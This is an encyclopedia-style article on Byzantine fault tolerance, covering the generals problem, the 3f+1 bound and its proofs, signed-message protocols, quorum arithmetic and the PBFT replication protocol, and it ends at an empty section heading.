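# Byzantine fault tolerance and redundancy against malicious components

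## Faults, replicas and the fault bound

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep giving correct service while some of its members behave arbitrarily. A faulty member may stop, compute wrong answers, or send false messages under an attacker's control. The topic is part of distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts run on separate machines and communicate by messages. The name comes from a story about generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors, who must agree on a battle plan by messenger. The best-known result is that, in the basic setting, the group can tolerate these faults only while fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

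Such systems are built around a consensus protocol, a set of rules by which separate machines agree on one decision. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) lists cloud databases, decentralised platforms and the systems that train and serve AI models among those that depend on these protocols. Many consensus protocols guard only against machines that stop. Guarding against machines that misbehave takes more resources, and an example with just three computers is enough to show why.

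### Three machines and a vote

A system can tolerate a faulty computer by giving three computers the same task and acting on any answer that at least two of them produce. Each computer is a replica, one of several machines that do the same work so that the system can keep running if one fails. If one replica computes 7 and the other two compute 5, the vote yields 5 and the user never notices the fault. Engineers call this fault masking. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that they knew of no way to build a reliable computer other than this kind of voting, apart from using intrinsically reliable circuits.

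A majority vote requires correct replicas to produce the same output, which they do only if they start from the same input. Any single input comes from one physical source, such as a sensor or a clock. If a faulty altimeter reports 1,000 metres to one replica and 2,000 to another, both replicas will work properly and arrive at different results. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation, and a majority vote on the outputs does not correct it.

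Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978), in *SIFT*, encountered the problem when synchronizing clocks. SIFT was an experimental aircraft computer whose processors had to keep roughly the same time. Traditionally, each clock read all the others and set itself to the median value. The argument that this method is safe with three clocks and one fault assumes that every clock reads the same value from the faulty one. It relies on the fact that the median must be either a good clock's value or a value between two good ones.

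Suppose clocks A and B are good, with A at 100 and B at 102, while the faulty clock C shows 99 to A and 103 to B. A has the values 99, 100 and 102, and B has 100, 102 and 103. In each case the median is the clock's own reading, so neither clock adjusts. If C continues to do this, A and B drift apart until the system fails, even though two of the three clocks still work correctly.

A and B cannot solve this problem by comparing the values they received from C. Suppose A receives one value from C, and B tells A that C sent a different one. Either C sent them different values or B is misreporting what C sent, and A cannot tell which. Wensley and colleagues reported that no method can synchronise three clocks if one of them may behave arbitrarily, and their own method needs four clocks.

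Byzantine faults can occur without malice. A worn component can emit a weak pulse that two slightly different detectors register at different times. Wiring every processor to the same input does not prevent such disagreement, as Lamport and colleagues pointed out, because a marginal voltage on the shared wire can register as a 0 at one processor and a 1 at another.

### Crashes, Byzantine faults and malice

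In a crash fault, a machine stops and sends nothing more. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, uses a stricter version, the fail-stop fault, in which the other machines can also detect the stop. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including equivocation and collusion with other faulty machines. Since stopping is one such departure, a protocol that withstands Byzantine faults also withstands crashes.

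Designers don't always assume arbitrary faults, mostly because tolerating them takes more machines than tolerating crashes. According to *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004), tolerating one faulty machine takes two machines if faults are always crashes and four if they may be arbitrary. Tolerating two faulty machines takes three and seven, respectively.

Assuming that machines fail only by crashing reduces the number of replicas needed, but it can make a system less reliable if the assumption is wrong, as Powell's example shows. His machines fail on average once in five years, and the mission lasts ten hours, so each machine has a chance of about 0.00023 of failing during the mission. If every failure is a crash, a pair of machines is lost only when both fail, which happens about 0.05 times in a million missions. A Byzantine-tolerant group of four loses its guarantee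 when any two members fail, which happens about 0.3 times in a million, so the pair is more reliable and uses fewer machines. But if one failure in a hundred is something other than a crash, a single misbehaving machine can defeat the pair. The pair then fails about 4.6 times in a million missions, some fifteen times as often as the group of four. The right choice therefore depends on how machines really fail, which cannot be determined from the protocol.

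The definition of a Byzantine fault covers only behaviour, so a fault can be Byzantine without anyone intending it. Google and Facebook, for example, have both found processor cores that silently compute wrong results. Frank and colleagues class these errors as Byzantine faults and put them at roughly 0.01% at Google, against an annual rate of 4% for ordinary server failures. Malice still matters, because an attacker looks for the pattern of messages that does most harm, which a random malfunction rarely produces. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, therefore design for an adversary who coordinates all the faulty machines and can delay messages between the correct ones.

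### Time, signatures and two kinds of guarantee

An attacker can make a correct machine look broken by delaying its messages. How much that matters depends on what the protocol's designer assumes about the network.

In a synchronous network, message delay and processing speed have known limits, so silence past a deadline proves a fault. Lamport and colleagues set the deadline at T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock, where T is the latest time a correct machine should start generating the message, μ is the maximum time to generate and deliver it, and τ is the maximum difference between correct clocks. An asynchronous network has no such limits, so a machine waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other side has stopped or is slow. In a partially synchronous network, limits exist, but either the designer does not know them or they take effect only after some unknown time.

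Relying on known limits on delay is risky when a system may be attacked. An attacker can slow down correct machines until the others expel them as faulty, and Castro and Liskov note that this is generally easier than taking control of one.

Digital signatures also weaken the attacker. A sender signs a message by attaching data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check, so other machines effectively cannot forge the message. In the three-machine example, if C must sign whatever it sends, B can forward C's message to A with the signature intact, and A can verify that B did not make it up. Two conflicting messages signed by C prove that C is faulty. Signatures cannot stop a machine from giving a false value of its own or withholding what it has received from others.

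How strong a signature has to be depends on the kind of fault. Lamport and colleagues found that simple arithmetic is enough against random malfunction. The message is multiplied by a secret odd number and divided by P, a power of two, and the remainder is the signature. A faulty machine will produce the right signature about once in P tries. Defending against what they call a "malicious intelligence" requires cryptography and the assumption that the attacker lacks the computing power to break it.

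A protocol must guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing forbidden ever happens, which for a group of replicas chiefly means that no two correct ones settle on different decisions. Liveness means that the required result eventually comes. Both are necessary because a system that never answers is safe but useless. The two guarantees can rest on different assumptions. Castro and Liskov's protocol stays safe however slow the network becomes, but it is live only if message delays do not keep growing faster than time passes. Some timing condition is unavoidable, because no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous network whose machines may fail.

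### The aircraft computer

The theory grew out of an engineering contract. SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance* recounts that in 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, for an experimental computer that could control an aeroplane's safety-critical functions. Airliners already carried computers, but the crew could take over if one failed. NASA was now studying fuel-saving aircraft with such small margins of stability that safe flight would depend on the computer's output.

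The usual requirement for such a machine was a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour over a ten-hour flight. Nobody can confirm this by testing, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so Wensley and colleagues on the SIFT team had to prove reliability mathematically. The proof had to cover every fault they could not show to be improbable enough, however far-fetched it sounded. They therefore designed the clocks to survive a component whose conduct "may seem unrealistically malicious".

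Three members of the group, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, formalized the problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In their model, each processor holds a private value, such as a clock reading. Every correct processor must end up with the same list of values, and the list must give the true value of each correct processor. By Lamport's later account, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. Robert Shostak found the four-processor solution and proved that three are too few, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Leslie Lamport contributed the version with signatures.

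The generals first appeared two years later, in a 1982 paper written mainly to give the problem a story and a name. Lamport had noticed that the dining philosophers problem owed much of its attention to its story. The generals were originally Albanian, but became Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

Knowledge of the problem spread slowly. In 1997, a former Boeing employee told Lamport that he had come across the papers in 1986 and that the company's passenger-plane designers had then taken the problem into account, but that its military-aircraft and space-station engineers still did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the nature of the fault, which is hard to imagine until somebody has described it.

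### What f stands for

A system has n replicas, and its designer assumes that at most f of them are faulty at any one time. The fault bound is the condition on n and f under which a protocol's guarantees hold. In its classic form, n must be at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one fault requires four replicas, two faults seven, and three faults ten.

The protocol assumes that at most f replicas are faulty but does nothing to enforce that limit, so running seven replicas does not keep the number of faults down to two. Pease and colleagues begin with a set of processors "of which it is known that no more than m are faulty", where m corresponds to f, and they do not address how anyone would know this. Their theorem says that the correct replicas agree if at most f are faulty. If f + 1 are faulty, the system may still work, but only by luck.

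Schneider sees an advantage in specifying fault tolerance by the number of faulty components a system can tolerate. The number makes explicit what correct operation depends on, which an average time between failures does not. It also measures the design separately from the quality of the parts. But he adds that designers typically choose the number from statistics on how often components fail, so confidence in it has to come from outside the theory.

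Powell uses the term "assumption coverage" for the probability that an assumption is true of the real system. Ignoring cases where a system behaves correctly even though its assumptions are false, the probability that it behaves correctly is the probability that it does so given its assumptions, multiplied by the probability that the assumptions are true. A correct proof raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second.

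Frank and colleagues quantify that second factor, which can change without affecting the truth of the theorems. Raft, a widely used protocol for crash faults, tolerates one failure when run on three machines (f = 1). If each machine has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at most one fails is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or 99.97%. With an 8% chance per machine, it drops to 98.18%. For a Byzantine-tolerant group of four machines, each with a 1% chance of failing, it is 99.94%.

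The arithmetic also assumes that machines fail independently, as did the original designs. The SIFT reliability model treats hardware failures as uncorrelated, on the grounds that the physical design stops a fault in one unit from spreading to another. This argument is reasonable for burnt-out circuits, but much weaker for a flaw in software that every machine runs, or for an attacker who has learned how to break into one machine and tries the same method on the next. Castro and Liskov also assume independent failures, and they say that under attack this would require each replica to run different code on a different operating system, with its own root password and its own administrator.

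Suppose the same three Raft machines still fail 1% of the time, but always from a single shared cause. All three then fail together 1% of the time, whereas independent machines would lose their majority 0.03% of the time. The system fails more than thirty times as often, even though each machine is as reliable as before. Frank and colleagues find that real faults cluster around software updates, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

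We can prove the one-third bound, but we can only assume that fewer than a third of the machines will fail, and that assumption needs its own justification.

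## Why agreement needs more than two-thirds honest

The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 comes from a small problem in which one machine holds a value and the others must agree on what it is. Lamport and colleagues arrived at this problem by breaking up the task of the Byzantine generals. Each general watches the enemy and sends an opinion to all the others. If all loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions, they can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, and reach the same plan. So the generals need only a reliable way to distribute one opinion, which they use once for each general.

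### The problem and its two conditions

In a single distribution, one general is the commander and the other n − 1 are lieutenants. The commander sends an order, and a solution must meet two conditions, which Lamport and colleagues call the interactive consistency conditions:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

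If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. IC1 adds a requirement only when the commander is a traitor, and then the loyal lieutenants can follow any order as long as they all follow the same one. In a computer, the commander is a source of input, such as an altimeter, and the lieutenants are the replicas that read it. IC1 requires the replicas to use the same reading, and IC2 requires them to use the true output of a working altimeter.

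Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it. The receiver can also tell when an expected message has not come, which requires a synchronous network, and a lieutenant who receives no order assumes "retreat". Traitors therefore cannot interfere with messages between two loyal generals. But the messages are oral, so a general who passes one on can misreport it, and nobody else can check.

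### Three generals cannot do it

Suppose there are three generals, one of them a traitor. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to obey the loyal commander and attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from the other lieutenant, so Lieutenant 1 must again attack.

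Lieutenant 2 is in the same position with the orders reversed. The commander said "retreat", and Lieutenant 1 reports "attack". Lieutenant 2 cannot rule out that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so IC2 requires a retreat. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

Lamport and colleagues advise the reader to be "very suspicious" of this argument, although its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible proofs of false statements and knew of no field in which informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, whereas a protocol might use a hundred. It assumes that a traitor can keep up a consistent lie through all of them, which a rigorous proof has to establish.

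The impossibility of three generals coping with one traitor extends to larger armies by simulation. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the simulated generals, which the method tolerates, so all the loyal lieutenants among the six would obey the same order. Each loyal lieutenant among the three could then follow the order that his own simulated lieutenants obey. This would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so the method for six cannot exist. The same argument rules out any method for 3f or fewer generals with f traitors, since each of the three would play at most f generals.

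Requiring only approximate agreement does not help. If three generals could ensure that loyal lieutenants attacked within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander named, they could also agree exactly. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided and copy him, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so one could never attack while the other retreated. Since exact agreement among three is impossible, approximate agreement is too, and replicas that exchange sensor readings cannot avoid the bound by accepting values that are close but not equal.

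### A proof that joins copies in a ring

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) gave a short rigorous proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*. It is easiest to follow for a version of the problem in which every machine starts with its own value, 0 or 1. The correct machines must all decide the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must decide that one. Three machines that could solve the generals' problem could also solve this version, by using that solution to distribute each machine's value in turn and then taking the majority, so proving this version impossible for three machines also proves the original impossible for them.

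Suppose that a protocol solves it for machines A, B and C, any one of which may be faulty. Take two copies of each machine, and start one set with 0 and the other with 1. Connect the six copies in a ring, in the order A0, B0, C0, A1, B1, C1 and back to A0. Each copy has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, just as it would in a group of three, so it can run its program as usual. Nobody designed the protocol for a ring, but the six machines will still do something. Consider three neighbouring pairs:

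- B0 and C0 both started with 0. They see what they would see in a group of three where A is faulty and behaves like A0 towards B and like A1 towards C. The protocol works in that group, so both decide 0.
- A1 and B1 both started with 1. They see what they would see if C were faulty and behaved like C0 towards A and like C1 towards B. Both decide 1.
- C0 and A1 started with different values. They see what they would see if B were faulty and behaved like B0 towards C and like B1 towards A. They must therefore decide the same value.

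C0 has decided 0 and A1 has decided 1, so the third requirement fails, and no such protocol exists. The proof holds however many messages the machines exchange and whatever those messages contain, which closes the gap in the informal version.

Comparable impossibility results are rare for programs that run on a single computer. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) says they are more common for distributed systems because many agents act at once, each with only local information, which makes problems harder to solve and impossibility easier to prove.

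The ring also describes how to carry out an attack. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, points out that the one faulty machine has to simulate four machines, or n + f in the general case, and hold a separate conversation with each of its two victims. Preventing this simulation could defeat the attack. If machines sign their messages, the faulty one cannot convincingly impersonate the others because it lacks their keys. Proof-of-work systems such as Bitcoin, where participants must solve puzzles that take a lot of computation, limit the attacker in another way, since it lacks the computing power to simulate so many machines. Such systems can withstand more than a third of participants being faulty, though less than half, without distributing keys in advance.

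Letting machines make random choices doesn't avoid the bound, even if the protocol is allowed to fail occasionally. The three requirements on the ring can never all hold in the same run, so at least one of them must fail in at least a third of runs. A later post on Decentralized Thoughts (2021) works out this extension and shows that the bound also applies to a weaker form of agreement.

### Four generals and one traitor

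With a fourth general, a simple procedure works, which Lamport and colleagues call OM(1), for "oral messages" with at most one traitor. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then tells the other two what order he received. Every lieutenant now has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants. He obeys the majority, or retreats if there is none.

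Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 2. Whatever Lieutenant 3 reports, two of Lieutenant 1's three votes are for attacking. Lieutenant 2 is in the same position, so both loyal lieutenants attack, as IC2 requires.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. The lieutenants truthfully report their orders to each other, so each has the same three values (attack, attack, retreat) and attacks. Whatever the commander sends, the lieutenants have matching lists and make the same decision, which satisfies IC1. With only two lieutenants, each would have one value from the commander and one from the other lieutenant, with no third value to break a tie.

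OM(1) takes two rounds and nine messages, of which three are orders and six are reports. More traitors require more rounds, because a traitorous lieutenant can give different reports to different colleagues. With seven generals, for example, the commander and Lieutenant 6 might both be traitors. The commander tells Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 to attack and Lieutenants 4 and 5 to retreat. After one exchange of reports, every loyal lieutenant knows of three orders to attack and two to retreat. Lieutenant 6 tells some of them "attack", which gives them a majority of four to two. He tells the others "retreat", which leaves them with a tie, so they retreat.

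The solution is to treat each report as an order. In OM(2), each lieutenant reports the commander's order by acting as commander in a separate run of OM(1) among the lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants then compare what Lieutenant 6 told each of them and settle on one value for his report, so their lists match again and they make the same decision. OM(3) uses OM(2) in the same way, and so on.

This works at every level because a traitorous commander is one of the f traitors, so at most f − 1 remain among the lieutenants. The next level must have more than 3(f − 1) lieutenants, and an army of more than 3f generals has more than 3f − 1 lieutenants.

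The number of messages rises steeply with the number of traitors. OM(2) with seven generals takes three rounds and 156 messages, and OM(3) with ten takes four rounds and 3,609 messages. Later protocols need far fewer messages, but they cannot improve on OM's number of rounds in the worst case. Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch proved in 1982 that any solution that copes with f traitors must sometimes take f + 1 rounds, the same number as OM.

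The procedure also assumes a direct link between every pair of generals. If a link fails, the receiver cannot tell whether the link or the sender is at fault, so Lamport and colleagues count a broken link as one of the f faults the procedure can tolerate.

### Signed orders

The three-general argument depends on a lieutenant being able to misreport an order undetected, which signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, but they let traitors sign for one another, since traitors may be working together.

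In the signed-message procedure, the commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant. A lieutenant who receives an order he has not seen before records it, adds his own signature and sends it on to everyone who has not yet signed. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies a fixed rule to the set of orders he has recorded. If the set has one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it has several, he can use any rule that all the lieutenants share.

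With signed messages, three generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the signed orders and both record the set {attack, retreat}. They apply the same rule to this set, so they reach the same decision. The two signed orders also show that the commander is a traitor. If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant cannot forge the commander's signature on a different order, so the loyal lieutenant's set contains only the true one.

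When there are more traitors, they could hold back an order and reveal it to one loyal lieutenant in the final round, too late for him to pass it on. The rule on signatures prevents this, because an order arriving in the final round must carry the signatures of f lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of those f signers is loyal and sent the order to everybody when he first saw it. If the commander is loyal, there is no second order to hold back.

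The procedure works for any number of traitors in a group of any size, although the problem is trivial with fewer than two loyal generals. It still takes f + 1 rounds. It also tolerates missing links better than OM, since it requires only that a path of loyal generals connect every pair of loyal generals.

Signatures remove the bound entirely only when the machines are relaying one sender's order. When each machine starts with its own value, and the correct machines must keep any value they all share, the correct machines must be a majority even with signatures. Suppose half of the machines start with 0, the other half start with 1, and everyone follows the protocol. The machines that started with 0 cannot rule out that the other half are all faulty and only pretending to be honest machines that started with 1, in which case they would have to decide 0. By the same reasoning, the other half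 would have to decide 1, so the two halves would disagree. So n must be at least 2f + 1, and Pease and colleagues showed that this is enough. Lamport later complained that engineers went on using 3f + 1 processors because they thought signatures required computationally demanding cryptography, even where random faults were the only concern.

A table of bounds on Decentralized Thoughts (2021) gives the same number for a replicated service that has to prove its decisions to outsiders. If half of the replicas may be faulty, the correct half must be able to prove a decision with only their own signatures. The faulty half could then produce an equally good proof of a different decision, and a client who had not watched the exchange could not tell which was genuine.

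### Delayed messages bring the bound back

The signed-message procedure needs a deadline, because the lieutenants must know when no more orders can arrive. In a partially synchronous network, they have no reliable deadline. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) proved in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that the minimum is then 3f + 1 again, with or without signatures.

Their proof compares three situations. For three machines A, B and C with one fault, they are as follows:

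1. C has crashed, and A and B both start with 1. A and B cannot wait for C indefinitely, so they eventually decide, and they decide 1.
2. A has crashed, and B and C both start with 0. They eventually decide 0.
3. Nobody has crashed. A starts with 1 and C with 0, but the network delays all messages between them. B is faulty and behaves towards A as it did in the first situation, and towards C as it did in the second.

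In the third situation, A cannot tell a slow C from a crashed one, so it decides 1. For the same reason, C decides 0. B signed every message it sent with its own key, so it forged nothing. A and C will discover the contradiction when their messages to each other arrive, but by then both have decided. For larger systems, the proof replaces each machine with a group of at most f machines, which covers every n up to 3f.

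The same limit follows from counting votes. Many protocols let a replica decide once it has matching votes from a quorum, a set of replicas large enough for its joint statement to count as a decision. Let q be the size of a quorum. Up to f replicas may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f votes could wait forever. Liveness therefore requires

q ≤ n − f.

Safety requires that two quorums never support different decisions. Any two sets of q replicas out of n have at least 2q − n members in common. If all the common members could be faulty, they could vote one way in the first quorum and the other way in the second. At least one common member must therefore be correct, since a correct replica votes only once. This requires

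2q − n > f.

Since q is at most n − f, the overlap 2q − n is at most n − 2f. It can exceed f only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

With four replicas and one fault, a quorum has three members. Any two quorums share at least two replicas, at least one of which is correct. With three replicas, a quorum can have only two members, so two quorums may share just one replica, which may be faulty. If replicas can only crash, they never vote twice, so sharing one replica is enough. The second condition becomes 2q − n > 0, and n need only exceed 2f.

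Castro and Liskov use a similar count to show that their protocol for replicated services uses the fewest replicas possible. A replica must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f others. The f that did not answer may be correct but slow, in which case f of those that answered may be faulty. The correct answers must still outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

The quorum conditions also let a designer choose different fault limits for safety and liveness. With ten replicas and quorums of seven, any two quorums overlap in at least four replicas, so the system is both safe and live with up to three faults. With quorums of eight, the overlap is at least six, so the system is safe with up to five faults but live with only up to two. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) state the general rule for replicated services in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*. A protocol can be safe while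 less than a fraction α of its members are faulty, and live while less than a fraction β are, only if α + 2β ≤ 1. If the two fractions are equal, each can be at most one third. In a synchronous network the condition is α + β ≤ 1, so equal fractions can be at most one half.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also show that damage beyond these limits can be contained if a system can detect a violation, roll back recent decisions and expel the culprits. This requires some limit on message delays around the time of the attack, though it can be a generous one. For protocols that are live with just under a third of members faulty, a first violation becomes possible once an attacker controls a third of the members. An attacker with just under five-ninths can force one violation but not two, and an attacker with just under two-thirds can force two but not three.

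Newer protocols need less communication to reach agreement, but the limit on faulty machines is the same. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) describes a protocol for partially synchronous networks with signatures, in which communication grows with n times the number of machines that are actually faulty. Agreement therefore takes little communication when few machines are faulty, but the protocol still requires that fewer than a third of all machines be faulty. The protocols in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) keep communication low when the machines must agree on large values. They tolerate faults in fewer than half or fewer than a third of the machines, depending on the timing model.

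### Networks with no time limits

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in a fully asynchronous network if even one machine may crash, no matter how many machines take part. This holds even if no machine lies and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

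The proof follows a system that is uncommitted, meaning it could still decide either 0 or 1. At least one starting state must be uncommitted. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, then changing the machines' inputs one at a time would at some point flip the outcome from 0 to 1 through a change to just one machine's input. But if that machine crashed before sending anything, the others would have no information about its input, so they could not reach different outcomes in the two cases. The longer part of the proof shows that, from any uncommitted state, the network can deliver any given waiting message at a moment that keeps the system uncommitted. By repeating this, the network can deliver every message and still prevent a decision forever.

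The result concerns liveness, and protocols can avoid it in two ways. A protocol can rely on time limits that eventually hold, but only for liveness, as partially synchronous protocols do. Alternatively, the machines can make random choices, so that they decide with probability 1, though no fixed number of steps guarantees a decision. Such randomised protocols exist for every n above 3f.

However, some simple designs cannot reach that limit. Asynchronous protocols commonly run in rounds, in which each machine sends a message, waits for n − f messages from the same round and moves on. Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025), in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience*, proved that no protocol of this kind can keep the expected number of rounds bounded when n is between 3f + 1 and 5f. With one fault, that range covers groups of four and five machines. Protocols for such groups need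 a richer pattern of communication.

### Voting on outputs

A plain majority vote needs only 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. If all the correct replicas run the same deterministic program on the same input, at least f + 1 of them return the correct answer, and the faulty ones cannot outvote them. A client can accept any answer that f + 1 replicas return, because at least one of them must be correct. The replicas don't need to communicate further with each other, and slow replies only delay the result.

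A service can tolerate f faulty replicas with 2f + 1 in total only if the replicas share the same input, and giving them the same input is the Byzantine generals problem. In Castro and Liskov's protocol with f = 1, a client accepts a result after two matching replies, but the service still needs four replicas because they must first agree on the order in which to process requests. Three replicas are enough if something outside the group, such as a trusted sender, guarantees identical inputs.

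The table gives the smallest n that tolerates f Byzantine faults, for f of at least 1.

| Timing | Signatures | Task | Smallest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | No | Pass on one sender's value, or agree when each machine has its own | 3f + 1 |
| Synchronous | Yes | Pass on one sender's value | No bound (trivial below f + 2) |
| Synchronous | Yes | Agree when each machine has its own value | 2f + 1 |
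| Synchronous | Yes | Run a replicated service whose decisions outsiders can verify | 2f + 1 |
| Partially synchronous | With or without | Agree, or run a replicated service | 3f + 1 |
| Asynchronous | With or without | Agree, by a deterministic protocol | Impossible, even for one crash |
| Asynchronous | With or without | Agree, by a randomised protocol | 3f + 1 |
| Any, if replies eventually arrive | Not needed if the client knows who sent each reply | Vote on the outputs of replicas that already share the same input | 2f + 1 |

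## Replicating a service among malicious machines

An agreement protocol lets machines agree on one value, but a file server or database handles a stream of requests, each of which may change the data that later requests read. Machines that replicate such a service must agree on which requests to process and in what order.

Suppose a bank account holds 100. One client asks to withdraw 50, and another asks the bank to add 10% interest. A replica that handles the withdrawal first ends with 55, while one that adds the interest first ends with 60. Neither replica has malfunctioned, but their balances now differ, and so will their replies to later queries about the account.

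State machine replication runs the same deterministic program on several machines. Schneider requires that every correct replica receive every request and that all correct replicas process the requests in the same relative order. If the correct replicas also start in the same state, they remain in the same state after each request and give the same replies, so a client can compare the replies and outvote a faulty replica. Replicas can process requests in different orders when the order doesn't affect the result, as with two deposits into the same account, which give the same final balance.

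### Why the program must be deterministic

A program is deterministic if its starting state and the requests it has processed completely determine its output. Schneider's definition requires the output to be "independent of time and any other activity in a system". Without determinism, two correct replicas could return different answers, and a voter could not distinguish that difference from one caused by a fault.

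Schneider's example of a program that breaks the rule is a controller that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a piece of equipment. Replicas on faster and slower machines would read the sensor at different moments and send different commands. The solution is to have a separate client read the sensor and send each value to the replicas as a request, so every replica calculates from the same number.

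Ordinary software has many dependencies of this kind. For example, a file server reads its own clock to record when each file last changed. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), one replica proposes a time and the others agree on it along with the request. That replica may be faulty, so the others apply a fixed rule to its proposal. In Castro and Liskov's file system, the replicas use the larger of the proposed time and one unit more than the latest time already used, so the recorded times can't run backwards. If a service needs a more trustworthy value, its replicas can agree on a set of 2f + 1 proposals and take the median.

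### One request through four replicas

PBFT builds on Viewstamped Replication, a protocol that Liskov's group at MIT developed in the 1980s for machines that fail only by crashing. To tolerate one Byzantine fault, PBFT uses four replicas, numbered 0 to 3. One of them, the primary, proposes the order of requests, and the other three are backups. The period under one primary is called a view. Replica 0 leads view 0, replica 1 leads view 1, and so on in rotation.

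A request passes through the system as follows:

1. **Request.** The client signs a request, adds a timestamp and sends it to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request the next free number, say 57, and sends the backups a signed message that ties the request to that number in the current view. A backup accepts the message if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request as number 57 in this view.
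3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica counts as prepared once it has the primary's proposal and matching prepare messages from two backups (2f), one of which may be itself.
4. **Commit.** Each prepared replica announces this to the others. A replica then waits until it has matching commit messages from three replicas (2f + 1), including its own.
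5. **Execution.** The replica executes request 57 after all requests with lower numbers and sends the result directly to the client.
6. **Reply.** The client accepts a result once two replicas (f + 1) have returned it.

The client's signature stops the primary from forging requests, and the timestamp stops replicas from executing the same request twice. But a faulty primary can still send one backup the withdrawal as request 57 and send another the interest payment as request 57.

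The prepare phase makes this equivocation harmless within a view. A replica is prepared only when three of the four replicas have backed the same request for number 57. Any two such quorums share a correct replica, so no two correct replicas can be prepared with different requests for number 57 in the same view.

The commit phase preserves the order of requests when the primary changes. Suppose replicas executed requests as soon as they were prepared. Replica 0, a faulty primary, proposes the withdrawal as number 57 to replicas 1 and 2 only. Replica 2 receives replica 1's prepare message, becomes prepared and executes the withdrawal. The network then delays replica 2's messages, so replica 1 never becomes prepared. Replica 1 takes over as primary and collects reports from replicas 0 and 3. None of the three has a prepared request for number 57, so replica 1 gives that number to the interest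 payment. The other replicas will then execute the interest payment as number 57, although replica 2 has already executed the withdrawal under that number.

With the commit phase, replica 2 must hear from three prepared replicas, at least two of which are correct, before it executes the request. A new primary has to collect reports from three of the four replicas, so it always hears from at least one of those two. A faster variant of PBFT executes requests at the prepared stage, but the client must then wait for three matching replies, and a replica may have to undo the request if the primary changes.

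### Replacing a bad leader

A faulty primary can ignore requests. If a client gets no reply in time, it sends its request to all the replicas, and each backup forwards it to the primary and starts a timer. If the timer runs out before the backup has executed the request, the backup calls for a view change, which makes the next replica in the rotation the primary.

The backup's message includes signed proof of every request it has prepared since the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a summary of the service's state, taken every hundred requests or so, that three replicas have signed. It lets replicas discard older messages and keeps the proofs short.

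The new primary needs these messages from three replicas, including itself. It proposes each prepared request again under its old number and fills any gaps with requests that do nothing. It also sends the backups the messages it used, so they can repeat the calculation and reject a primary that has dropped or altered a request.

Frequent view changes could halt the service, so PBFT limits them. A single faulty backup cannot cause one, because at least f + 1 replicas must ask for it. Because the role of primary rotates, faulty replicas can lead for at most f views in a row. If a new view also fails to make progress, the replicas wait twice as long before trying the next, so that a slow network doesn't make them replace one good primary after another.

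### The cost in normal operation

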